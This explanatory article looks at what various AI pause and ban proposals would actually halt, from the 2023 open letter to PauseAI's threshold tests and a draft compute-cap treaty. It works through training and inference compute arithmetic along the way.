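# Which AI activities pause and ban demands would stop

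## How AI models are made and used, and what could be stopped

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some employees of AI companies have called on governments and developers to pause, cap or ban parts of AI development. A stop demand is any such call, whether for a six-month halt or a permanent one. These demands often use the word "pause" but differ in what they would halt, so a company could fully comply with one while continuing work that another would forbid. Some cover only the largest training runs. Others cover releasing models, further training existing ones, the computing power that runs them, or research into better methods.

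A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run is a computation that adjusts the weights so that the model performs better. Inference means running the model to produce output, without changing the weights.

### From idea to use

Work on a model starts well before its main training run, with research on how to arrange the parameters, which data to use, and how to make training faster or more stable. Researchers try these ideas on small models first, because a mistake there wastes little computing, but the trials add up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, found that final training runs took only a minority of the computing that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each used for research and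 development. At OpenAI, the rest went to scaling experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data, among other things. A stop order aimed at research would forbid this exploratory work. An order aimed only at very large runs would leave most of it lawful, as long as each experiment stayed small.

The next stage is pre-training, the first large training run, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text that developers and data workers have collected, cleaned and filtered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

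Leading companies publish few details, so the best-documented models are smaller ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model. Pre-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and used about 5.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The team was applying a recipe it already had, so this timetable doesn't include work on substantial new research ideas. Pre-training is the easiest stage for a regulator to target because it is one long, expensive event with a start date. A stop order at this stage would forbid developers to start or continue a run above some size.

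Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text competently but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task or a style of behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as needing a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labour.

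Post-training's share of the work varies by project. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on another openly documented model, gives about 4,000 chip-hours for post-training out of some 250,000 in all, which is under 2%. For Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 days out of 56, or 16% of the time, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. An order against further training would forbid all of this work, as well as the routine fine-tuning that developers use to keep a released model current without repeating pre-training.

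Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Testing requires inference and a good deal of staff time, and some tests also require further training. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds* that evaluators fine-tune a model before judging it, to bring out everything it can do. An order that forbade all further training would therefore hinder thorough safety testing unless it included an exemption.

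Deployment means putting a model to use, and a company can deploy a model to its own staff before the public hears of it. Staff might use it to write code or run experiments. Internal use requires chips but no customers, and outsiders can see very little of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the main gaps in public knowledge. A ban that covered only public release would not stop internal use.

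Before releasing a model to outside users, the developer adds a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and usually adds filters against harmful requests. Customers use the system through a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. A company could comply with an order against continued use by switching off a service it hosts, but once people have downloaded the weights, the order would have to reach everyone who has a copy.

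Inference by customers is the last stage, and it continues for as long as customers use the model. Each question uses chips while the model writes its answer. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. The estimates rely on near-final projections and a reported profit margin, so the second digit of each is unreliable, but the two amounts are clearly of similar size. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run a vast number of copies of it. A halt to large training runs would therefore free those chips for inference.

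### Five targets

A stop order can apply to any of five things along this path. Deployment needs two rows because keeping a new model off the market is different from withdrawing one that people already use.

| Target | What an order would forbid | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Starting or continuing a run above a set size | Smaller runs, release, use, research |
| Further training of existing models | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models that already exist | Use of those models as they stand; new pre-training, unless a separate rule forbids it |
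| Deployment: first release | Offering a new model to outside users | Training the model and using it inside the company |
| Deployment: continued use | Operating a model that is already on the market | Training, research and unreleased models |
| Inference computation | Running models beyond a set amount or speed | Training, and lighter use |
| Research on methods | Developing better architectures, data or training techniques | Training and use with known methods |

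An order against continued use would remove a particular product from the market, whereas a limit on inference computation would restrict how much computation people can use to run a model. Under such a limit, the model might stay on sale, but nobody could run it above a certain speed or use more than a certain amount of computation on one problem. The limit could also apply to the developer's own staff, whom a market withdrawal would not affect.

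The boundaries between the targets are also unclear in other cases. When a company runs one model to write training data for another, the computation is inference, but its purpose is training. Reinforcement learning also involves both, since the model has to produce its attempts before anyone can score them. A small experiment with a new method is both a training run and research. A drafter who names one of the five targets without saying whether it includes these cases leaves much of that decision to whoever enforces the rule.

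Limiting one target may also require limiting another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI models become more capable through both more computation and better algorithms, so limiting one still allows progress through the other. They add that if developers have already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, a ban on training comes too late, and governments would have to control inference as well.

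### Counting the computation

Most proposals that limit training set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's A100, an older chip that Heim and Koessler use as an example, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

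Two approximations cover most of what a reader needs. Both apply to a dense model, one in which every token passes through every parameter. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

- to train the model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- to run it takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of where the numbers come from. As a token passes forward through the model, each of the N parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 × N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works back from the prediction error to find how to change the weights. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6 × N operations per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need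 to Know* splits the backward pass into two equal parts, one to calculate the change to each weight and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Inference has no backward pass, so producing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nearly 32,000 A100s running at top speed would need a week to do this. Running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens, or several thousand words, takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. One A100 at top speed would need between six and seven seconds for that. Real chips run well below their top speed, so both the training and the answer would take longer. The model would have to write three billion such answers to use as much computation as its training did.

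A popular service can reach three billion. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the example model would use as much compute in 300 days as its training did.

These approximations ignore the work a model does in relating each token to all the others in the text, which grows with the text's length. By the formula in How To Scale Your Model, this extra work exceeds the rest only beyond about 64,000 tokens for a model whose layers are around 8,000 numbers wide; at 10,000 tokens it would add something like 16%. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N has to be the number of parameters active for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters that used a tenth of them at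 a time would take about as much computation per token to train as the dense model above.

### Why rules count training computation

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run or a model. Lawmakers adopted such thresholds before most campaigners did. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The example model would be below both thresholds. Crossing either threshold brings duties to report, test and secure, but does not stop any activity. A stop demand can use the same threshold and prohibit anything above it.

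The main attraction of limiting computation is that it can be calculated from N and D before training starts. Companies already do this calculation because they have to book the chips. Rule-makers want to limit ability, but nobody can measure a model's ability until the model exists. Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the central reason for limiting computation, since containing a dangerous model may be impossible once someone has trained it.

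Outsiders can also check the figure. A firm that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this to a regulator without seeing the customer's data or design. Checking is harder where the developer owns the chips or has reason to hide them. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate the world's AI chips and, at first, to give inspectors ongoing physical access, partly so they can tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one.

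Training costs also rise with computation, so a compute threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic. Actual costs appear to be higher. By the 6 × N × D rule, Olmo 3's pre-training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's rate. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole 56 days at $2.75 million, but that includes the full cluster throughout, even on days when half of it was enough, as well as restarts after crashes and repeated post-training runs.

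Finally, a model's ability roughly tracks the computation used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When they allocated computation optimally, loss was proportional to computation raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the computation cut the loss by around 11%. This pattern held over a very wide range of sizes, which gave developers good reason to expect that a bigger training run would produce a better model.

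But the link is loose. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, describe a chain in which computation correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. They would use a threshold to pick out models for closer study, but not to decide on its own which safeguards a model needs. A ban set at a fixed number of FLOP relies more heavily on the measure, even though since 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

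People also disagree about which training to count. The AI Act's preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking computation to performance concerned pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model). They also argue that many firms repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, and each would have to measure again. Counting only pre-training was a sensible way to decide who had to file a report in 2024. The choice matters more in a stop order, because a limit that counts only pre-training permits any amount of further training on an existing model.

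## The 2023 open letter and its six-month pause on training

The best-known stop demand of 2023 was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately halt "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It did not mention FLOP. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released earlier that month. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed.

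### Who had to stop, and for how long

The letter was addressed to "all AI labs", but few of them were doing the training it asked them to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published a week later, describes the call as aimed at "a very small pool of actors". A laboratory that couldn't have trained a model beyond GPT-4 could comply without changing anything. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, but the letter didn't specify a deadline or who would verify the pause.

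The letter called for a pause of at least six months. During that time, laboratories were to work with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and which should make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter didn't make these protocols a condition for restarting, so a company that waited six months, wrote no protocols and then started its next big training run would have kept to the pause but ignored the call for protocols. According to the FAQ, the wider work of coordination and regulation would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

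The letter called for a pause on training, but news reports often described the pause more broadly. Kahn's (2023) Fortune article, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, described a pause on the "development" of more powerful AI, under a headline about a ban on "creating" it. Years later, The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* described the letter as a call to pause advanced AI research. Development includes testing, harness-building and release, and research includes small experiments, but the letter's operative sentence mentions none of these. The letter also states that it does not mean a pause "on AI development in general".

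### What "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean

A laboratory trying to obey would have had to decide whether "more powerful" meant size (the number of parameters), the computation used in training, or what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's wording varies. The letter refers to "more powerful" systems and to a race to "ever-larger" models. In the FAQ, the pause is on "models larger than GPT-4", and the institute's newsletter uses both "large models" and "powerful models".

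A smaller model can take more computation to train than a larger one. By the 6 × N × D rule, the example model in the previous section, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A model with half as many parameters and four times as many tokens would take twice that, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the limit were set at the first model's level, the second model would be allowed under a limit on size but not under a limit on computation. OpenAI had not published either figure for GPT-4, so its competitors would have had to guess the limit under either measure.

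The FAQ responds to an imagined reader who complains that nobody knows what the phrase means. It says most researchers considered total training computation a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". This suggestion, which gives no number for the threshold, is the nearest the institute came to a definition. The FAQ also says it does not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit organisations, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign.

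The choice of reading also decides whether OpenAI could have kept training GPT-4 itself:

| Reading of "more powerful" | Does it forbid further training of GPT-4? | When would the laboratory know? |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | No, since further training changes their values but not their number | Before training |
| More computation in one run | Only if the new run alone took more than GPT-4's original training | Before training |
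| More computation in total | Yes, since any addition puts the total above GPT-4's | Before training |
| Greater ability | Yes, if the training made the model better | After training |

The letter's text fits the first two readings best. It calls for AI research and development to be "refocused" on making existing state-of-the-art systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Developers would have trouble making a model more accurate or robust without training it further, so a ban on all further training of GPT-4 would have prohibited work that the letter calls for.

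### What the letter left alone

The passage on refocusing is the letter's only request about the direction of research. It is separate from the pause and doesn't list any methods for researchers to give up. A team looking for a cheaper way to train models could have continued its work under the letter, provided it tested its ideas on small enough models.

The FAQ explicitly says that the pause does not cover "all AI research and development" or the use of systems already on the market. It limits the pause to "frontier runs", meaning the largest training runs by the largest developers. The letter also called for governments to track highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability", but this oversight would not have taken any chips away.

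Neither document deals with a model that a company had finished training but not yet released. Read literally, they would have let the company release it, since the training was over. According to the FAQ, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, whose president, Marc Rotenberg, also signed the open letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission that same week to stop new GPT releases, which would have blocked a finished GPT model. The two demands hardly overlap, because a halt on releases would have let OpenAI train a bigger model and keep it in-house, which the letter would have ruled out.

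### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) called the six-month moratorium "better than no moratorium" but thought the letter asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt and so could not learn from it.

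*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, reproduces his own demand at length. The demand begins with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might have exempted AI trained only for biology, but not if the exemption complicated matters. He also wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and to track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted governments to be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

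Closing the clusters would stop much more than the letter's pause on training would. Yudkowsky describes them as the places "where the most powerful AIs are refined", so his stated concern is training, but companies can use the same machines to answer customers' questions. If the clusters were shut, nobody could run a large model for millions of users, even if the model itself remained legal.

Besides the shutdown, he asked for a ceiling on the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, and wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He didn't give a starting number or define "large". He did explain why the ceiling has to move, and the letter has nothing equivalent.

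Suppose a government sets a ceiling of C FLOP on training runs, and better methods later let developers reach any given ability with 1/a as much computation. A run at the ceiling would then produce a model that would have needed a × C FLOP when the rule began. To hold ability steady, the government would have to lower the ceiling to C/a.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same performance would take one-eighth of the computation after two years. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would then have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ to block the same models. If it didn't change, it would allow models that once took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also thinks limits on computation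 should tighten over time. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, with fewer people and chips devoted to improving them, so the ceiling could fall more slowly.

Unlike a fixed ceiling, a falling one has the drawback of gradually restricting smaller developers. On the same schedule, the 10²⁵ ceiling would fall in a little over two years to about 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute used to pre-train the openly documented Olmo 3. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) considers the extreme case, in which training methods and ordinary computers have both improved so much that a laptop could train a cutting-edge model. Governments would then have to restrict laptops or accept that the ban was over. He still thought a total stop might gain a few decades.

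Like any limit on training, a falling ceiling does nothing about models that already exist.

### The overhang objection

The most discussed objection to the letter is that progress held back by a pause on training would arrive all at once when the pause ended. People call this an overhang, or a compute or hardware overhang when they mean chips. It featured heavily in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, hosted by Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The announcement, *Debate series*, lists eleven participants, including people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Epoch AI and Redwood Research and an unnamed researcher at a major AI laboratory. According to Alexander, they all thought AI was dangerous.

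Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. During the pause, nobody trains a model above the limit.
2. Chips keep getting better and more plentiful during the pause, and researchers keep finding better training methods.
3. When the pause ends, laboratories can use all of this at once.
4. The first model after the pause is therefore a bigger jump over its predecessor than any single model would have been without one.
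5. One big jump is more dangerous than several small steps that end in the same place.

Only premise 2 depends on the pause covering training alone. Belrose (2023) points out in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the letter, like most pause proposals, would not stop hardware research, and thinks this is politically unavoidable because GPUs have so many other uses. The letter would also allow most research into methods to continue. If a pause also stopped chip production and research, far less new hardware and research would accumulate for use when it ended, but it would be a much larger demand and much harder to enforce.

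The size of the jump would depend on the length of the pause. Belrose assumes that the computation a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, so it grows 16-fold in ten years. Over the letter's six months, it would grow by only about 15%. Better methods would add to this. At the rate Carlsmith cites, they halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, which brings the combined six-month gain to a factor of roughly 1.9. By Kaplan and colleagues' relation between computation and loss, that would lower a model's loss by about 3%. This leaves out any extra chips that companies bought while they waited, which could matter more than either better methods or the growth in what a given sum buys. Still, six months looks too short for a very large jump to build up, and the objection is much stronger against a pause of several years.

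The argument depends on premise 5 more than it seems to. It doesn't show that the first model after the pause would be more advanced than AI would have been by that date anyway. At worst, laboratories catch up with the path they would have followed. The pause therefore did harm only if a smooth path is worth more than the time gained. Belrose believes it is, and attributes almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps. Developers make AI safe by repeatedly observing how a system behaves and correcting it, which works best when each system is only a little stronger than the last. Belrose adds that a pause would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, so they would learn less in the extra time than its supporters hoped.

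Most replies in the debate kept the idea of a pause but changed its design. One proposal was to lift the pause gradually, which weakens premise 3. Belrose had anticipated this and argued that the legally available computation would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause, and that governments were unlikely to manage a careful phase-out. David Manheim preferred a pause that would last until governments had set up an AI regulator, similar to a drug regulator, to examine each new frontier model for signs of danger. Developers would then never be free to train whatever they liked. Carlsmith later argued for something similar, with safety standards at every new level of ability instead of a single pause after which the race resumes.

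Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defended a stop with no planned end. Such a stop avoids the jump for as long as governments can enforce it, but the overhang of stored-up progress keeps growing. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, warned that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the whole overhang or need increasingly draconian international pressure to sustain it.

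Another reply is that a pause will create some overhang, so it should be timed to help safety research the most. Safety researchers learn most from advanced models, so the best time to pause would be just before AI becomes dangerous, and March 2023 was probably too early. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause" and notes its obvious weakness, which is that nobody might recognise the right moment when it comes.

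None of the eleven participants argued for the plain six-month pause the letter proposed. Alexander says the organisers couldn't find anyone to do so, although many participants had signed the letter. He describes it as a compromise that people signed to show support for various stronger positions. Manheim thought afterwards that many opponents had been arguing against something different from what supporters were proposing, which isn't surprising given how much the letter left open.

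A later post on the same forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, challenges premise 2. It lists six-month pauses on training runs among the options with significant downsides, and proposes a hard cap on all the computation a company uses for research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. It keeps a limit on individual training runs only as a backstop against evasion. Because researchers need chips to test new methods, the cap would also slow work on those methods, so fewer improvements would have built up by the time it was lifted. The letter would have let a company move all the chips reserved for its next big training run into research.

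### What an obedient laboratory could still do with GPT-4

OpenAI could perhaps have obeyed the letter without changing its plans. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. The first reason Alexander gives for why people in the debate saw little point in a six-month pause is that most of them expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Companies could have collected data, tested designs on small models and ordered chips during the pause. The Decoder later concluded that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

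During the pause, OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4, signed up new customers and built better harnesses around the model. On the first two readings in the table, it could also have kept fine-tuning GPT-4 and applying reinforcement learning to it. It could have used GPT-4 to write training data for smaller models, which would have been below the limit on any reading as long as they stayed weaker than GPT-4.

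It could also have spent more computation on each answer. Belrose noted in the debate that language models do much better when they can brainstorm many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and that better hardware makes this cheaper. Existing models would therefore keep improving during a pause on training, even with their weights unchanged.

A pause on training would still leave room for heavy use of existing models. Writing one answer of 10,000 tokens takes the example model from the previous section 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a thousand attempts at the same question take 2 × 10¹⁸, or a little under two hours on a single A100 at top speed. The cluster that trained the model in a week could make a thousand attempts at each of about three million questions in another week, or nearly 80 million questions over a six-month pause. Extra attempts help only if a person or program can pick out the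 good ones, which is far easier for mathematical proofs and code than for essays. In 2023 this looked like a minor gap in a demand aimed at ever-larger models, but reasoning models have since made computation at the time of use one of the main sources of progress.

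## PauseAI's proposal and the 2024 draft treaty on compute caps

PauseAI turned the open letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" into tests that a regulator could try to apply. According to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty, and unlike the letter, it doesn't specify how many months a pause should last. In its proposal of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) would permit training above its limits only if the system's safety can be guaranteed. It accepts that this may never be possible, in which case the ban would be permanent.

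### Three tests for a forbidden model

Under the October 2024 proposal, a model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if any one of these is true:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters (a trillion);
- its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its expected abilities exceed GPT-4's.

PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

GPT-4 may exceed the compute threshold, since Epoch AI has estimated that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, OpenAI would have needed a safety guarantee to continue fine-tuning GPT-4. The open letter, on its most natural readings, would have allowed this fine-tuning without a guarantee.

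The tests give different results for a small model with a lot of post-training. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The company then uses another 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, and the finished model solves more of these than GPT-4 does.

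| Test | The example model | Forbidden? | When would the company know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion, or 3% of the limit | No | Before training |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of the limit | No | Before training |
| Ability | Better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming | Yes, if being better in some fields is enough | During or after post-training |

Reinforcement learning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the parameter test doesn't cover it. The compute test counts it, but the company could use 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on post-training, 2.7 times what it used on pre-training, before reaching the limit. Only the ability test covers this model, because that test depends on what the model can do.

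A ban on training has to apply before the training happens, so someone has to forecast the result. Kaplan and colleagues found a relation between computation and loss, but it doesn't predict how many programming problems a model will solve after reinforcement learning. The company can make the best guess, but it has a reason to guess low. PauseAI doesn't specify whose expectation counts, whether a model must beat GPT-4 on average or only at something important, or how much computation evaluators may use per answer. The example model might lose to GPT-4 with one attempt at each question but win with a hundred.

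During post-training, developers alternate between training and testing, so an inspector could measure the model after every round and halt the work once it matched GPT-4. PauseAI asks for oversight during training runs, which could include these checks. But most of the ways it suggests to verify a pause, such as tracking GPUs, monitoring energy use and inspecting data centres, show how much computing a company is doing. Of the methods it lists, whistleblowers and inspections of the developers themselves would give a regulator the most information about a model's abilities.

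### How the wording changed

By 4 February 2025 the group had dropped the comparison with GPT-4, and PauseAI (2025) calls instead for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". On its own, this phrase would change the coverage considerably. A threshold fixed at GPT-4 would cover any developer that passed it, however far ahead the leaders were. Under the new wording, a company a year behind the leaders could argue that its next model wasn't among the most powerful at the time.

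The detailed tests prevent most of this. PauseAI kept both size limits and replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% at launch, so the new threshold is close to the old one.

The kind of ability that counts changed to performance on MMLU, which rewards broad knowledge. Small models tend to know fewer facts than large ones. If the company expected its 30-billion-parameter model to score 80%, the model would be allowed under all three of the 2025 tests, even though it writes better programs than GPT-4. An expected exam score is easier to argue about in advance than whether a model is "more powerful", but it misses more of what post-training can add.

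The new wording also uses the tests to define a "general" model. Read literally, this definition would include a weather-forecasting model with more than a trillion parameters, although the same passage says that PauseAI is not targeting narrow systems.

The version of PauseAI's proposal dated 5 April 2026 would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, and object to the instructions or values its developers had given it (PauseAI, 2026). The earlier versions would let the new agency refuse a deployment because of dangerous abilities, but they contain no such veto.

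PauseAI uses looser language when it addresses supporters. In their 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe the demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development". Their intended end state, a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, is narrower, because development can include research and testing. They explain that PauseAI doesn't typically write policy and that a movement needs one clear demand to rally behind. Holly Elmore, director of the separate organisation PauseAI US, writes that both the treaty and the pause could take many forms. She leaves open whether AI would have to stay below some line forever, and what principle would set that line.

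### Permission for smaller runs and new releases

Both the 2024 and 2025 versions would create an international agency with powers over models well below the ban's threshold. New training runs of models above a certain size would need the agency's approval, and PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example of that size. Olmo 3, with 32 billion, is far below the trillion-parameter limit but would need approval, as would the example model. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $4,200 at the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. Many university groups could afford that, so the agency might receive a great many applications.

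The approval rule could also close some of the gap that the size tests leave. It applies to new training runs, whether or not they produce new models, so fine-tuning a downloaded model with 7 billion parameters would seem to need permission too. But PauseAI doesn't say on what grounds the agency should refuse a run below the ban. PauseAI's page *mitigating pause failures* cites the worry that a complete pause would hold back safety research as one reason for allowing certain runs.

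Deployments would also need the agency's approval. Independent testers would first try to make a model misbehave and check it for dangerous abilities, and a model that had any could not be deployed. This would cover models that a company had finished training but not yet released, which the open letter did not cover. PauseAI doesn't define deployment, so it is unclear whether a company would need approval to use a model internally. Neither version explicitly asks companies to withdraw models already on sale, and neither limits how much computation customers may use.

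Among its other measures, PauseAI proposes to ban training on copyrighted material, with no minimum model size. This could stop more training than the main ban. Copyright covers most of the text on the web, so unless the ban allowed licensed use, it would prevent ordinary pre-training even of small models. PauseAI presents the measure as a way to slow progress and to help with inequality and copyright disputes.

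PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware, and that tracking GPUs would then no longer work. Its long-term policies therefore suggest considering limits on publishing better training algorithms and "runtime improvements", which let people get more out of a finished model. Such limits would slow the spread of a new method, but the laboratory that discovered it could still use it. Leading companies already publish few details, so the limits would most affect universities and open developers such as the Allen Institute.

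PauseAI also suggests considering limits on advances in hardware, including chip design and lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. It goes further in *Mitigating pause failures*, where it responds to Belrose's overhang objection by saying it also supports a pause on relevant improvements in computing. The treaty measures in the 2024 and 2025 proposals don't include this.

### A treaty that bans possession

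The draft treaty on compute caps, from November 2023, is older and stricter than these versions of PauseAI's proposal. Miotti wrote it as a complete legal text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) while at the AI company Conjecture. The title page lists only him, but the reference list in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists Akash Wasil as co-author.

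The treaty starts with a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's compute limit. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above that threshold, by armies as well as civilians. A company could not keep such a model on its servers even if nobody ran it, and people who had downloaded the weights would have to delete them. The Allen Institute has already published the weights of Olmo 3, whose pre-training took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. That is too close to the threshold for the 6 × N × D rule to show whether the model exceeds it.

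A regulated band lies below the moratorium and begins at the Danger Threshold, 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system in this band would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards. Miotti's examples include information security, risk assessments, forecasts of dangerous abilities and outside audits. One A100 at top speed would reach 10²¹ FLOP in a little over five weeks, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost about $700. The band would therefore include student projects, and because users must also comply, a shop with a modest chatbot could need to show that it follows the safeguards.

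The treaty also bans human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they use. The small model with heavy post-training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the Moratorium Threshold, so the treaty would forbid it regardless of its abilities. If the company got the same abilities from 8 × 10²³ FLOP, the model would be in the regulated band. It would then be illegal only if it reached human level at a wide variety of intellectual tasks or counted as highly dangerous in some other way, so being better than GPT-4 at programming would not be enough.

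Some of the definitions leave gaps. Miotti defines "compute" to include the resources for running models, but the thresholds count only the compute required to develop a system. The treaty sets no numerical limit on how many chips may run a model below the moratorium threshold. He also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a company could argue that very little of its training counted. A revised draft could easily correct this.

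States would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year. Miotti expects they will need to lower it because of better algorithms and new prompting techniques, which improve a model's results without more training. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP after a year to block the same abilities.

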